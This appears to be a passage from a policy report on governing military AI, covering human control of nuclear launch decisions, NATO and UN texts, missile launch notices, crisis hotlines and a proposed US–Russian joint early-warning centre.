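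The bill's future is uncertain. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version in July, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill by mid-November. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027. The debate also touches on command entanglement. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions for closer technology and intelligence sharing with Israel, fearing they could limit Washington's freedom to protect its own interests.

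### Human control of nuclear weapons

Public commitments on nuclear weapons limit AI's role in the final order more firmly than its role in the warning that leads to it. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop a president from relying on a mistaken AI warning.

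In a 2022 UN working paper, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Early warning informs such decisions, so the promise could cover a shared radar network, though Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement is not binding either.

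One American safeguard has since weakened, at least in public. A 2024 framework barred US agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden order behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance". The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that may cover them.

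### NATO and international texts

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to decision support as well as weapons. CSIS notes that each principle still needs detailed guidance, and that a NATO review board oversees how the alliance applies them. NATO cannot force members to comply, but it has more influence over software it buys itself. For example, it could require useful logs in its own version of Maven.

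About 60 governments have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is voluntary and explicitly covers decision support. Shanahan reports that a draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text left out nuclear weapons. A separate blueprint, endorsed by about 60 governments in Seoul in 2024, contains a similar commitment, but China did not endorse it.

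In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to such systems. It passed another in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite American and Russian opposition. Both resolutions are recommendations. Governments also have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so negotiators of a stricter treaty would first have to decide whether it covered the software that chooses an interceptor.

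| Text | Whom it covers | Force | Does it reach allied warning and interception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US military | Binding policy, which the Pentagon can revise | Yes for American weapons that fire automatically, probably not for separate advisory software |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | US government | Statement of policy | Only where it affects nuclear use |
| 2022 working paper | Britain, France, United States | Political promise | Possibly nuclear warning, not ordinary interception |
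| Biden–Xi agreement | China, United States | Political promise | No |
| NATO's AI principles | NATO and its members | Political commitment without enforcement | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration | Governments that endorsed it | Voluntary | Yes, including decision support |
| UN resolutions | All UN members | Recommendations | Yes for military AI in general, without specific rules |

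The law of armed conflict binds all these states whatever software they use. It requires them to take precautions to spare civilians but does not specify how many sensors must agree or which officer may raise an automation setting. Allies would have to put those details into their own agreements.

### Launch notices

Advance notice of a missile test can stop an adversary from mistaking it for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the planned launch and impact areas. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. More than 140 states have joined the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct, which also calls for launch notices, but China, Iran and North Korea have not.

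Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch, but the message had not reached the warning crews. Notice can also reach one ally but not another. China told the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but Japan said it had received no notice.

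Warning software could use these notices directly. A rocket that leaves the announced place at the announced time and follows the expected path is less likely to be an attack. But a matching notice should not suppress the alarm, because an attacker could announce a test to disguise a real strike.

### Crisis lines and a shared warning centre

Crisis lines are too slow for most interceptions, but they can help afterwards. If Russia damaged an allied radar during a conventional war, for example, it could use the line between Washington and Moscow to say that it was not preparing a nuclear strike, though American leaders might not believe it. Crisis lines also work only if the other side answers. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls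 that April. Allies need to agree who will speak for them, since an adversary that heard different explanations from Warsaw, Washington and NATO might trust none of them.

A shared warning centre would offer more than a telephone call, because officers from different countries could work side by side with launch data from each country. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and President Putin signed an agreement to build a joint centre in Moscow, staffed by American and Russian officers. The centre never opened, as disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up and relations then worsened, partly over American missile defence.

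Russia and the United States temporarily shared missile warning data around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado to watch for false warnings caused by computer date errors. This shows that the two militaries could cooperate in this way for a few weeks when relations were reasonably good. It is weak evidence that they would trust each other's data in a crisis, when either side might have a reason to lie.

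The Moscow centre would have been most useful for explaining a third country's launch or a puzzling reading on one side's sensors. Reviving it now would be difficult even without the political hostility. American warning depends partly on radars on allied soil, so allies might want a say over what data Washington shared, and a centre without China would leave out a growing nuclear power. A smaller step would be to draft a message in advance that Washington could send to Moscow within a minute of launch, explaining that the interceptors from Alaska were aimed at a North Korean missile.
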